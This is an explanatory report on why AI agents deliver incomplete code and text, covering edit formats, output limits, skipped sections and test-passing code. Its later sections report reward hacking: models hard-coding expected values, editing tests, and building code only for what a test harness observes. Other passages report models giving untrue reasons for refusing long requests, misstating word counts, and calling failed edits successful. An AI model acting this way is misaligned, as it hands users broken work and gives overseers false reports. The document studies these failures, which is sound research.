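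The last three rows use what the researchers call structure-aware diffs. To prepare the training data, a program parses the old file into a tree of functions and control blocks, finds the smallest block that contains each change, and widens the selection until its text is unique in the file. The model learns to write out both the old and new versions of that block in full. A text search that tolerates some differences in spaces and blank lines is enough to apply the edit. Cheng and colleagues argue that this works better because models have trained mostly on well-formed code, and a fragment that starts in the middle of one statement and ends in another is unnatural for them. Aider's developer reached a similar conclusion when he asked models for high-level diffs.

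For the final row, the researchers labelled each training example with whichever format took fewer tokens, and the model learned to choose the shorter format in more than 90% of cases. On 80 tasks with longer input code, the version that used whole functions wrote an average of 482 tokens, compared with 648 for full rewrites, and solved slightly more tasks (40.7% against 39.8%). For the longest code, the researchers reported a saving of more than 30%.

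Much larger models were poor at this choice when given only a prompt and one example. GPT-5 picked the format that used fewer tokens 56.5% of the time, and in 24.2% of cases its choice was more than 50% off in token count. An agent that leaves the choice to the model may therefore rewrite whole files unnecessarily, which gives the model more chances to leave code out.

The paper mentions informal placeholders as a habit of current models but doesn't count them, so it can't show that structure-aware diffs reduce elision. These diffs do limit the damage, because an elision in the new text can only delete code inside the block or function that the diff replaces. Most of the test files were also short. The longest had about 2,100 tokens, far fewer than the 10,000 in the shop's file, where leaving code out would shorten the output most.

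### A separate model for the edits

In *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), the main agent names a file and describes the change in plain words, and a second model, the editor, reads the file and writes the edit. This resembles the sketch format, except that the main agent's message contains no code that could be mistaken for the file. A third model, the viewer, reads files for the main agent and passes on only the relevant parts. GPT-5 was the main agent, and the smaller GPT-5 mini did the other two jobs. In the baseline, GPT-5 did everything itself, editing with the exact-match `str_replace` command from Anthropic's *text editor tool*.

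The researchers tested each arrangement three times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which each fix is checked by running the project's own tests.

| Arrangement | Issues resolved | Edits without a format error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 69.9% | 93.4% | $243.7 |
| Separate viewer | 70.3% | 94.3% | $225.0 |
| Separate editor | 71.3% | 96.1% | $268.3 |
| Separate viewer and editor | 72.0% | 96.9% | $200.1 |

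The editor alone raised costs by 10% because the main agent looked at more files before describing each change, so the overall saving of 17.9% depends on the viewer. Models that were worse at exact matching benefited more from the arrangement. In smaller tests on 100 issues, the share of edits without a format error rose from 75.6% to 93.9% with Kimi K2 as the main agent, and from 79.6% to 95.9% with GLM-4.7.

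An edit counts as successful here if it has no format error, so the log-entry edit that emptied `refund` would count. These figures therefore show that a second model gets more edits into the file, not that the edits are complete. The resolved rate, which rose by only 2.1 points, is the better guide because the project's tests may fail when code goes missing.

A weak editor model can reduce the share of issues a system resolves. Zhang and colleagues also tried Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as the editor. Only 68.6% of its edits had no format error, and the system resolved 68.5% of issues, fewer than the single-model baseline. They then trained it to choose between search-and-replace blocks and full rewrites. The reward was based on comparing its output with the file from the original pull request, after removing comments and spacing from both. A rewrite that elided code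 would get no reward, because the placeholder comment is removed before the comparison and the code it stood for is missing. After training, the share of edits without a format error rose to 81.1% and the resolved rate to 69.9%, the same as the baseline.

The main editor prompt in *SWE-Edit* uses a search-and-replace format, which is safer than rewriting whole files but still allows a full rewrite. If the search block is empty, the harness replaces the entire file with the text that follows. A model that leaves the block empty and then writes "rest unchanged" will delete all the code it didn't write out.

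### How current tools treat an elision

Claude Code's three checks on an edit cover whether the model has read the file and whether the old string matches. None of them covers the new string, where a placeholder would replace real code. In another agent's source code, koda_core's *validate.rs* rejects an edit if the new text contains an omission placeholder such as "// rest of code ...", and returns the error to the model, which can then write the lines out. The check runs before the agent asks the user for approval. The file's summary lists the check for edits but not for full rewrites, where a placeholder could delete more code.

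Roo Code, a coding assistant that runs inside a code editor, tried checking file length. Roo Code's *write_to_file* describes a full-file tool that required the model to state how many lines the new file had, and warned the user if the content looked incomplete by comparison. A model that wrote 41 lines would trigger the warning if it had stated 1,000, but not if it had stated 41. Models also count lines badly, and Roo Code (2025) removed the line count in December of that year, partly to avoid errors from wrong counts.

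A write tool can also show what it replaced. A test in the source code of atomcode-core, a library for coding agents, requires the write tool to report how many lines the old file had. For the shop's file, the model would see that the old version had 1,000 lines, just after writing 41. The message comes too late to stop the overwrite, but it gives the model a reason to check the file.

Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026) describe a change in May meant to make rewrites rarer by steering the Gemini models towards the edit tool for small modifications. Gemini CLI also asks the user to approve every write and every replacement, and Roo Code's full-file tool shows the proposed change next to the old file, where 960 deleted lines are hard to miss. These safeguards depend on a person reviewing the changes, but on several paid plans Claude Code now starts in a mode where a classifier decides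 most approval requests instead of the user.

Rejecting a bad edit solves the problem only if the agent then repairs it. *Gemini 3 Pro constantly failing to edit files*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes the model carrying on after the message "Model produced a malformed edit" and reporting the task as successful. The file was intact, but the requested change was missing. This single complaint doesn't show how often agents do this.

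## How output-length limits cut off or thin out long work

A long document or file can end too early in two ways. The model may reach the output limit while it is still writing, so the text breaks off in the middle of a sentence or function. Or it may end the text cleanly far below the limit, after leaving out or compressing much of what the user asked for. A harness can detect the first case with a single check, but the second is harder to catch because the provider reports it the same way as a complete answer.

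### How a response ends

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including a special one that ends the text. A response normally ends when the model produces this end token. If the response reaches the output limit first, the provider's software cuts it off.

The provider uses a field called the stop reason to tell the harness how the response ended. Anthropic's *停止原因与回退*, the Chinese edition of its guide to these values, lists seven, and five of them matter most for unfinished work.

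| Stop reason | Meaning | Anthropic's advice |
|---|---|---|
| `end_turn` | The model finished on its own | Use the response |
| `max_tokens` | The response reached the limit set in the request | Raise the limit or continue the response |
| `model_context_window_exceeded` | The response filled the context window, the space that input and output share | Treat the response as truncated |
| `tool_use` | The model is calling a tool | Run the tool and return the result |
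| `refusal` | The model declined to answer | Read the details and retry with another model |

The harness sets the `max_tokens` limit in each request, and it can be far lower than the most the model could write. The example in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* allows Claude Opus 5.5 only 10 tokens to explain quantum physics, so the answer is certain to be cut off. Sample code in Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* gives 64,000 tokens as the maximum for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI has a similar setting, `max_output_tokens`, for its GPT-5 models. If a developer set the limit to 4,096 tokens and never changed it, the harness will cut off any file longer than about 400 lines, even if the model could have written more.

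### Reasoning uses the same allowance

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, this can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response. Developers don't see these tokens, but OpenAI bills them as output. The output limit covers both the reasoning and the answer (reply in the forum thread *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*).

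Suppose a user asks for a report of 25,000 words and the harness sets the limit at 32,000 tokens. English text runs to about three words for every four tokens, so the length of the report that reaches the user is roughly

words = 0.75 × (output limit − reasoning tokens)

| Reasoning tokens | Words delivered | Share of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24,000 | 96% |
| 12,000 | 15,000 | 60% |
| 24,000 | 6,000 | 24% |
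| 32,000 | 0 | 0% |

Even with no reasoning, the report would lose its last thousand words. Delivering the full report after 12,000 tokens of reasoning would require a harness limit of about 45,300 tokens. The amount of reasoning also varies between runs, so the output for the same request can break off at a different point each time.

In *O4-mini returns empty response because reasoning token used all the completion token*, a developer reports the case in the last row, getting no text at all from one of OpenAI's reasoning models. A reply in the thread says OpenAI renamed the output-limit setting from `max_tokens` to `max_completion_tokens` because it now limits the output the developer pays for, rather than the length of the visible answer.

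If the report has ten equal sections, the 60% version stops at the end of the sixth. Costs, risks and recommendations often come late in a report, and so does any note about what the author left out. A cut therefore tends to remove that note along with the content. If the cut falls at the end of a paragraph, the stop reason may be the only sign that anything is missing.

### A file write cut in the middle

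An agent writes a file through a tool call, which is part of the model's output. The model writes the tool's name, the file's path and the file's contents as structured text, with the contents in quotation marks. If the model reaches the output limit partway through the contents, it never writes the closing quotation mark. With the shop's 1,000-line file and a limit of 4,096 tokens, this would happen around line 400.

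When the output limit cuts off a call, Anthropic tells developers to retry it with a higher limit. If the limit is already the model's maximum, a retry will break off in about the same place, and the agent has to split the file into smaller writes.

When a harness ignores the stop reason, the result depends on how it parses the cut-off call. A strict parser rejects the call and leaves the file unchanged. The model may then receive a formatting error that doesn't mention length, and send the same long call again. A lenient parser might add the missing quotation mark and bracket and run the call. The shop's file would then shrink to its first 400 lines, much as it does when a full rewrite contains a "rest unchanged" marker.

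A harness may treat a truncated plain-text response as the final answer. The sample handler in Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* has a separate branch for `max_tokens`, and a last branch that returns the text unchanged for `end_turn` and any other value. Without the `max_tokens` branch, a report that broke off at 60% would go to the last branch and reach the user as a finished answer. The sample has no branch for a full context window, so a program that copies it will return responses truncated for that reason as if they were finished.

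### Why models stopped at 2,000 words

In 2024 most models stopped long before reaching any of these limits. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave eight models 48 requests for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. They set the output limit to each commercial model's maximum and to about 32,000 tokens for the open models, and confirmed that no response reached it. All eight models wrote at most about 2,000 words. When asked for more than 10,000 words, the models gave shorter responses on average because they refused more often.

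The researchers suspected fine-tuning, the stage after the main training in which a model learns from example requests and responses. To test this, they fine-tuned GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on three versions of the same set of 180,000 examples. Each version left out responses above a different length.

| Longest response in the training set | Share of examples kept | Longest output of the trained model |
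|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two sets differ by only about 3,400 examples, but the longest output doubled. Only about 180 of the 180,000 examples had responses of more than 2,000 words, which fits the ceiling that the researchers had found in other models. GLM-4-9B's main training included much longer texts, but this did not raise the ceiling. Many fine-tuning sets also consist of responses written by other models, so the ceiling passes from one model to the next. The explanation is less certain for the commercial models, because the experiment covered only one model and the makers of the commercial models don't publish their fine-tuning data.

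Bai and colleagues then produced longer examples with a pipeline called AgentWrite. A model plans the text as a list of paragraphs, each of 200 to 1,000 words, then writes them one at a time with all the earlier ones in its prompt. With this pipeline, GPT-4o could write about 20,000 words instead of about 2,000. The researchers used it to answer 6,000 requests for long texts, mostly in 2,000 to 10,000 words, and added the results to the 180,000 ordinary examples. Two small open models trained on the mixture could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words in a single response. The mixture had fewer than 100 examples of 20,000 words or more, which Bai and colleagues think is why the models didn't write longer responses.

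To measure how well a model met a length request, they used a score of 100 for an exact match. If the model delivered l′ words of the l words requested and fell short, the score was

100 × max(0, 1 − (l/l′ − 1)/2)

By this formula, a 2,000-word response scores 25 if the user asked for 5,000 words and 0 if the user asked for 6,000 or more. On requests for more than 4,000 words, the GLM model scored 80.3 with training on the long examples and 0 without it.

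But long examples alone were not enough. In another run, the researchers replaced the 6,000 new examples with 6,000 texts from pre-training data, also 2,000 to 32,000 words long and many of them from web pages, and had a model invent a request to go with each. The score for requests above 4,000 words stayed at 0. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the texts' messy formatting and the artificial requests. Their summary, that output length follows the lengths seen in fine-tuning, therefore seems to hold only when the examples resemble what users ask for.

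### What changed by 2025

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests for texts of 16 to 8,192 words, in English and Chinese. Some of them no longer had the 2,000-word ceiling. The table shows approximate average lengths of the English responses, calculated from the study's average deviations.

| Model | Asked for 4,096 words | Asked for 8,192 words |
|---|---|---|
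| GPT-4o | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,100 | 900 |
| o3-mini | 4,300 | 1,600 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 3,200 | 6,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4,800 | 6,800 |
| LongWriter, 8 billion parameters | 4,800 | 5,600 |

The researchers also asked each model for the maximum length its provider claimed, up to 32,768 words. Even among the longest 10% of responses, only seven of the 26 models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, consistently reached the requested length. Most of the others stopped well below their token limits.

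LongWriter's training helped with long requests but made the models worse at shorter ones. On requests for 8,192 words, the two LongWriter models scored 22 and 32 points higher for length than the models they were trained from. But when asked for 1,024 English words, the smaller one wrote more than twice that on average. When asked for about 16,000 words, both averaged under 8,000, short of the 10,000 to 20,000 that Bai and colleagues had measured with their own prompts.

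A model's own word count is a poor check on whether its output reached the requested length. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked each model to state at the end how many words it had written, and told it not to repeat the target. Most of the stated counts were closer to the requested length than the actual counts were. GLM-4-9B-Chat stated counts that matched the request even when its text was a different length. An agent that reports writing 8,000 words may therefore only be repeating the instruction.

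Reasoning models can partly make up for this by counting words in their reasoning, but that uses the output allowance. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked for exactly 1,024 words and wrote 5,910 words of reasoning, in which it drafted the story and counted it sentence by sentence. It concluded that it had "1024 words exactly", but delivered 1,088. At more than five words of reasoning per word of the answer, this method can't work for a 25,000-word report under a 32,000-token limit. When the same model had to write 8,192 words, it planned an approximate length for each part instead of counting a draft.

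The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, so it doesn't show at what length later models start to compress their text.

### Refusals and partial attempts

o3-mini's average fell from 4,300 words to 1,600 when the requested length doubled. A model that can write 4,300 words can presumably write more than 1,600 on another request, so the drop doesn't reflect a lack of ability. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that models sometimes declined long requests, and they sorted these cases into two "lazy strategies". In a direct refusal, the model writes almost nothing beyond an apology and perhaps an offer of something shorter. In a refusal with attempt, it announces that it can't write the full text and then supplies an outline, a summary or an opening.

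The researchers found these cases by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "exceeds the capacity" and "platform limitations". They counted a response containing such a phrase as a direct refusal if it had fewer than 100 words, and as a refusal with attempt if it was longer. Both kinds were negligible at requested lengths up to 1,024 words, stayed below 5% for most models at 4,096 words, and rose above 10% on average at 8,192. o1-mini and o3-mini each came close to 50%, with o1-mini mostly making partial attempts and o3-mini mostly refusing directly. Meta's Llama models had the lowest rates.

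These counts are approximate because the search covers the whole response. A story in which a character says "I'm sorry" would count as a refusal with attempt, and longer stories are more likely to contain such a phrase.

The reasons in the models' refusals were often untrue. For instance, o1-mini responded that a piece of 8,192 words "exceeds the capacity of a single response", although 8,192 words take about 11,000 tokens and the researchers had set the limit at 65,536 tokens or the model's own maximum. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's safety training discouraged long answers as a side effect. But they also report refusals in a base model, which had only been pretrained, so safety training can't be the whole cause.

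A user who gets a refusal at least knows that the text is incomplete, but most of the short responses probably gave no such warning. When asked for 8,192 words in English, GPT-4o produced about 12% of that length on average. Even if half of its responses had been refusals with no content, a rate that only the two worst models approached, the other half would have averaged less than a quarter of the requested length.

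### Skipped chapters

Some responses have a beginning and an end but no middle. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for texts with 5 to 500 numbered sections, such as the chapters of a novel or the days of a diary, and ran each request five times. The prompts told the model not to stop until it had written every section, then to print a line saying the text was finished.

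In one run, a model asked for a 40-day diary wrote a fantasy novel instead. It wrote Chapters 1 to 10, skipped the next 29, wrote Chapter 40, "Reflections on Eternity", and then stated that the text was finished. Someone who looked only at the opening and the ending would have no reason to doubt that the novel was complete. The chapter numbers reveal the gap here, but a report without numbered sections could skip from the background to the conclusions and still read smoothly.

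This is a single example, and the study doesn't report how often models skip sections. But it reports that models failed about half the time on requests of up to 50 sections, and that no model completed the task beyond 50. The table shows some results for 100 sections. The last column is the standard deviation of length over the five runs, divided by the average length.

| Model | Average words | Average sections | Variation in length |
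|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 2 | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 10 | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 7 | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 21 | 2.2% |
| LongWriter, 8 billion parameters | 6,320 | 45 | 45.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped after two sections every time, so low variation here doesn't indicate reliability. LongWriter's model wrote by far the most, but its length varied so much that one good run is weak evidence of how the next will go. These are again older models, from 2024 and early 2025.

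In another run, a model wrote three short chapters, then a question as if from the user, asking for more detail, and stopped. A different model wrote 18 sound chapters, then two ungrammatical ones, and filled Chapter 21 with strings of near-synonyms for "admired", which a word count would include even though they add nothing to the text.

To look for causes, He and colleagues measured how strongly two small Qwen models attended to the prompt's instructions while writing a 40-part diary. Attention rose briefly at the start of each new section. In the model that skipped ahead, it spiked unusually high just before the skip. In the other, it dropped to almost nothing after about 1,500 tokens and the text became repetitive. He and colleagues describe these patterns as correlations and don't claim that they cause the failures. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote only about 14 of 50 sections when it always chose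 its most likely next token, and about 10 when asked for 100, so random sampling isn't the main cause.

### Omissions in short answers

Short texts can be missing content too. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model three requests: a multi-part question about quantum mechanics, a list of 8 to 10 challenges in aligning AI with human values, and a 1,000-word essay. GPT-4o left two of five topics out of the physics answer, listed only five challenges, and wrote 326 words of the essay. DeepSeek's essay had 130 words. When the prompt also asked for as much detail as possible, GPT-4o's essay grew to 988 words and DeepSeek's to 712, but GPT-4o's list got slightly shorter.

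Ma and Liu conclude that the models could have written more but were too strongly inclined to be brief, perhaps because training had rewarded short answers. Their experiment can't settle this because it had only three prompts. The detailed version also changed the temperature, which controls randomness, so the effects of the instruction and the temperature can't be separated. The essay result is also unusual. In LIFEBench, which used far more prompts, GPT-4o's English responses to requests for 1,024 words were only 7% short on average.

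The missing list items are harder to explain away, because the request asked for at least eight and the model gave five, however one measures quality. A length ceiling can't be the cause, since the whole list took 299 words. Forgetting is also unlikely. In a separate test, Ma and Liu put 12 facts at the start of a conversation and then added hundreds of words of irrelevant text at every turn. GPT-4o still recalled all 12 facts correctly after about 140 turns, and DeepSeek did so after 200. But recalling a fact is easier than carrying out every part of a request, so the test shows only that the instructions were still available to the model.

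### Getting the whole text

If a response reaches the token limit, the harness can send the partial text back and ask the model to continue. The remaining 10,000 words of the 25,000-word report take about 13,300 tokens, which fit in a second response even after another 12,000 tokens of reasoning. The join needs checking because the model may repeat a paragraph or restart the section. The harness also needs a signal that the text is incomplete. The novel that jumped to Chapter 40 ended on its own, so its stop reason would have indicated a complete answer, and the harness would not have asked for more.

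Writing in sections helps with both kinds of early ending. If an agent saves each section to a file before starting the next, it loses at most one section when its output is cut off. Each section can also be short enough for the model to write in full. With AgentWrite, GPT-4o's length score on requests above 4,000 words rose from 5.6 to 86.8, and its quality score, assigned by a GPT-4o grader, rose from 85.3 to 87.5. Across all requests, coherence and clarity fell by about 2%, and some texts repeated points from earlier paragraphs. When the model wrote the sections in parallel, without seeing the others, coherence fell by 6%.

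Before writing each new section, the model has to read everything it has written so far. For a report of 25 sections of 1,000 words, this adds up to 300,000 words of input. Any requirement the model leaves out of its plan will also be missing from every section. An agent's turn ends with its first message without a tool call, so the work can stop after six of ten planned sections unless the harness compares the file with the plan.

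Training on longer examples addresses the cause of the length limit, but only people who can fine-tune the model can do it. In LongWriter, it raised the limit from about 2,000 words to somewhere above 10,000, but the resulting models wrote too much when asked for shorter texts, and their output varied widely from run to run. GPT-4o wrote the examples using AgentWrite, which sometimes produces repetitive text with too many summaries, so the trained models may do the same.

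He et al. tried to prevent early endings without training the model. Their method sets the probability of the end token to zero until the model has started the last section, and raises the probability of the next heading once a section has reached its target length. On the 100-section task, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 15,651 words in 88 of the 100 sections with the method, compared with 445 words in about 10 sections without it. Three human raters also scored the texts written with the method higher for fluency and coherence. Another version, for texts without numbered sections, uses the requested total length instead. Both versions require access to the model's token probabilities while it writes. Forcing a model to continue also doesn't ensure that the extra text adds anything.

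Methods that get a model to write more in one response also make it more likely to hit the token limit. A model that stops by itself after 2,000 words stays far below a 32,000-token limit, but one that writes 20,000 words will reach it if it also uses about 5,300 tokens for reasoning. A harness that doesn't check stop reasons may start delivering truncated files after its developer switches to a better model.

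## Hard-coded return values and code that only satisfies the tests

Code that hard-codes return values or special-cases test inputs can be full length, run without errors and pass every test, yet lack the logic the user asked for. An agent can easily find the values to hard-code because it can usually read the project's visible tests and run them repeatedly.

### Why wrong functions pass

Suppose the shop's project has two tests for `refund`. Order 1001 has a balance of $40, and order 1002 has a balance of $25.

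```python
def test_refund_within_balance():
    assert refund(1001, 40)["status"] == "ok"

def test_refund_above_balance():
    with pytest.raises(RefundError):
        refund(1002, 60)
```

The first test passes if the function confirms the refund, and the second passes if it raises an error. The working version of `refund` passes both, and so does this one:

```python
def refund(order_id, amount):
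    if order_id == 1002:
        raise RefundError("amount not refundable")
    return {"status": "ok"}
```

This function never looks up a balance or calls the payment provider. It rejects every refund on order 1002, including valid ones, and confirms refunds of any amount on all other orders without paying them. Replacing the condition with `amount > 50` would also pass both tests. That version is harder to spot, because a reviewer could mistake 50 for a limit the owner had set.

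Each of these tests checks a single input. If f is the correct function and the tests cover the inputs x₁ to xₙ, any function g passes as long as g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) for each of those inputs. With 1,000 orders and whole-dollar amounts from 1 to 100, there are 100,000 possible inputs. Even if the function only had to accept or reject each one, 2^99,998 different functions would pass both tests. Each further test halves that number, so a thousand tests in total would still leave 2^99,000.

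Even a small set of tests is useful because programmers normally write a general rule based on the requirements. A wrong rule tends to give wrong answers for many inputs, so a few tests will probably catch it. This reasoning fails when the author fits the code to the tests, which is one reason benchmark designers hide some of them.

Hidden tests also cover only some inputs, so an incomplete fix can pass them by luck. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang, Pradel and Liu of the SWE-bench benchmark, in which 29.6% of the fixes that passed the tests behaved differently from the fix written by the project's own developers. Some of these differences may be harmless, since an issue report often leaves details open and two sound fixes can handle them differently. Still, the figure shows that tests can leave a lot unchecked even when the agent can't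 see them.

### What Claude 3.7 Sonnet did when its attempts failed

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, a report on the model's tests and risks, describes how the model came to add special cases to pass tests. It usually started with a general solution, ran the tests and revised the code when they failed. After repeated failures, it sometimes special-cased the tests that still failed. Most often it returned the expected value directly, but sometimes it changed the test to match the code's output. Special-casing tended to happen when the model couldn't find a complete solution, when tests contradicted each other, or when unusual inputs didn't fit a general rule. The model often marked the special case with a comment.

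Anthropic calls the behaviour occasional and says its user testing missed it because it mostly appeared after several failed attempts. Automated text classifiers found it in records of the model's training. Anthropic attributes it to reward hacking, meaning the model learned to earn rewards in ways the designers of the training tasks hadn't intended. The company reduced the behaviour before release but did not eliminate it.

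Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes four examples from one task. The function `integral_over_range` takes a formula and two end points and must calculate the area under the curve between them. Anthropic deliberately put an error in the fourth test, which expected 0.152621 instead of the correct answer, about 0.8427.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet first wrote a correct solution but couldn't work out why the fourth test failed. It then special-cased all four tests, returning a fixed number whenever the formula matched. The new code ignored the end points, so it would return one third for the integral of x² over any range, although the integral from 0 to 3 is 9. This broke three formulas that had worked. In the second example, the user told the model not to hard-code test cases and to say so if a test was wrong. The model still added a special case for the fourth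 test, but it applied only to the end points in that test.

Claude Opus 4 also added a special case when the user asked only for the function. It multiplied its correct answer by 0.152621 / 0.8427007 to match the test, and noted at the end of its report that the expected value appeared to be wrong. When the user added the instructions against hard-coding, it kept the general solution and told the user that the fourth test was incorrect.

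### How often Claude models hard-coded answers

Anthropic reports that hard-coding fell by an average of 67% in Claude Opus 4 and 69% in Claude Sonnet 4 across several evaluations, compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the share of attempts in which each model gamed the task.

| Evaluation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems prone to gaming, judged by a classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
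| The same problems, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, simple request | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with instructions against hard-coding | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| First training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

Anthropic chose the problems in the first two rows because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tended to game them. That makes that model look worse than it would on a neutral set, so part of the newer models' improvement probably comes from the choice of problems. The classifier flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost twice as often as the hidden tests did, perhaps because a function with a special case for one input can still be right for the others. The hidden tests flagged the two newer models more often than the classifier did, but some of those flags may have been for ordinary bugs.

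The impossible tasks look like normal user requests, but a faulty test or missing dependency that the user doesn't mention makes them unsolvable. An agent can still pass the tests by special-casing or changing them, or it can report that something is wrong. Instructions against hard-coding made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a large difference to the newer models.

Anthropic corrected these figures in September 2025, raising the rate for Claude Opus 4 with the instructions from 5% to 19%. The instructions therefore cut that model's rate by a factor of 2.7, though the table's caption still gives a factor of more than nine. The 67% average may also predate the correction. The mean of the six corrected rates is 61% lower for Claude Opus 4 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 69% lower for Claude Sonnet 4.

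More recent rates are available for two models. Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and *Section 4a*, a summary on an independent website, gives its results on impossible coding problems.

| Model | Simple request | With instructions against hard-coding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

According to the summary, Claude Mythos Preview hacked less often than any earlier model. But Claude Sonnet 4 had scored 7% with the instructions in 2025, well below 20%, so the two evaluations probably used different problems or wording. Their results can't be combined into a single trend. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 attempts per model. If each model did make 40 attempts, the two models differed by only three attempts on the simple request.

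Anthropic has released several models since then. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the company said in November 2026 that the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did as well as or better than recent versions on most alignment measures. That claim is too general to show how often the new models hard-code answers.

### Impossible tasks as a measure

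*ImpossibleBench* (2025) also changes coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests. For `refund`, this could mean keeping the rule that a refund can't exceed the balance, but changing the second test to expect "ok" for a $60 refund on an order with a balance of $25. Any function that passes must break the rule, so the pass rate directly measures cheating, and nobody has to decide whether a particular piece of code is a hack.

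Frontier models cheated frequently on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, in which newer models hard-coded less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The explanation may be that more capable models find ways to cheat more easily, but training can discourage them from doing so. Anthropic changed its training tasks, rewards and monitoring between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models to reduce gaming. A company that doesn't do this may see hard-coding increase as its models improve.

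These rates are much higher than users should expect in everyday work, because an impossible task can't be passed honestly, whereas most real tasks have a solution that a capable agent often finds. A rate of 37.5% therefore shows what a model does when it is stuck. How many hard-coded answers reach users also depends on how often agents get stuck, which the impossible tasks don't measure.

### A component library that nothing used

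Tests can also pass when the code works but isn't the code the user requested. Ma and colleagues at Microsoft asked agents to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, the company's collection of interface components. The original uses React, and the new version had to use Angular, another toolkit for building web pages. The table lets people select rows, sort them, resize columns and move between cells with the keyboard. The researchers asked for a library of "standalone, reusable building blocks" that other programmers could put in their own pages. The agents could read the original source code, about 5,800 lines, so there was little doubt about how the table should behave.

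The researchers checked the results with 222 automated tests that operate the table in a browser. A library can't run in a browser by itself, so the tests need a small demo page that displays the table. The tests check how the demo behaves, not where its code is. If an agent writes the sorting code directly into the demo, the sorting tests pass even if the library can't sort.

Both agents were versions of GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each did the task three times under each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

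- **No test suite.** The prompt told the agent to check its work against the original and stop when it believed the work was complete.
- **Test suite with a warning.** The agent could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. The prompt described the suite as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Test suite without the warning.** The prompt told the agent to finish when the tests passed and it had covered everything the task required. It also left out some of the earlier guidance.

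The researchers then inspected four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They counted a part as dead if the library had working code for it but the demo used its own copy, and as absent if the library had no such code. Each row of the table covers 12 parts, four from each of three runs.

| Agent and condition | Tests passed, out of 222 | Dead parts | Absent parts |
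|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no suite | 177, 165, 189 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, suite with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, suite without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, no suite | 148, 166, 173 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, suite with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, suite without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3 | 7 |

With the suite, 11 of the 12 runs passed at least 221 tests, but seven of these had at least one dead or absent part. In one GPT-5.5 run, the whole table was in a single 1,758-line file and there was no library. In another, the agent wrote while working that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library had no code for selection, sorting or resizing.

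The researchers confirmed that all 12 dead parts had no effect on the tests by disabling the relevant library code and running the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, the demo still passed all 29 resizing tests with the library's resizing code switched off. In a Claude run where the demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

Without the suite, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries, with 33 to 74 tests failing. They wrote their own unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, but never tried the table in a browser as a user would. One Claude agent considered browser tests but decided against them because "the unit tests cover the logic". Most of these failures disappeared when the agents had the suite, but the work took much longer. Claude took 17 to 27 minutes without the suite and 65 to 221 minutes with it, running the tests 35 to 114 times.

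Even when Claude's demo used the library, other parts of the work were missing from the runs with the suite. All three Claude runs without the suite included their own unit tests and the file needed to publish the library as a package, but none of the six with the suite included either.

### What the three conditions can separate

The runs without the suite show what an agent builds and checks when it is given no tests, and comparing them with the other runs shows what changes when it can run the tests as it works. The second condition also shows whether a warning is enough to keep the agent focused on the library. The warning may have been enough for Claude, but two of the three GPT-5.5 runs still had three dead parts each. The third GPT-5.5 agent never ran the suite. It finished in about nine minutes with a library and no demo, and passed 161 tests, much like the runs without the suite.

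The third condition changed several instructions at once, so the increase in dead and absent parts can't be attributed to removing the warning alone. The first comparison also has a possible confound, because the agents with the suite received the original's demo pages and had to build their own demo before they could run any tests. Having to build a demo might lead agents to put code there instead of in the library, even without tests. A fourth condition, with a required demo but no suite, would separate the effect of the demo requirement from that of the tests.

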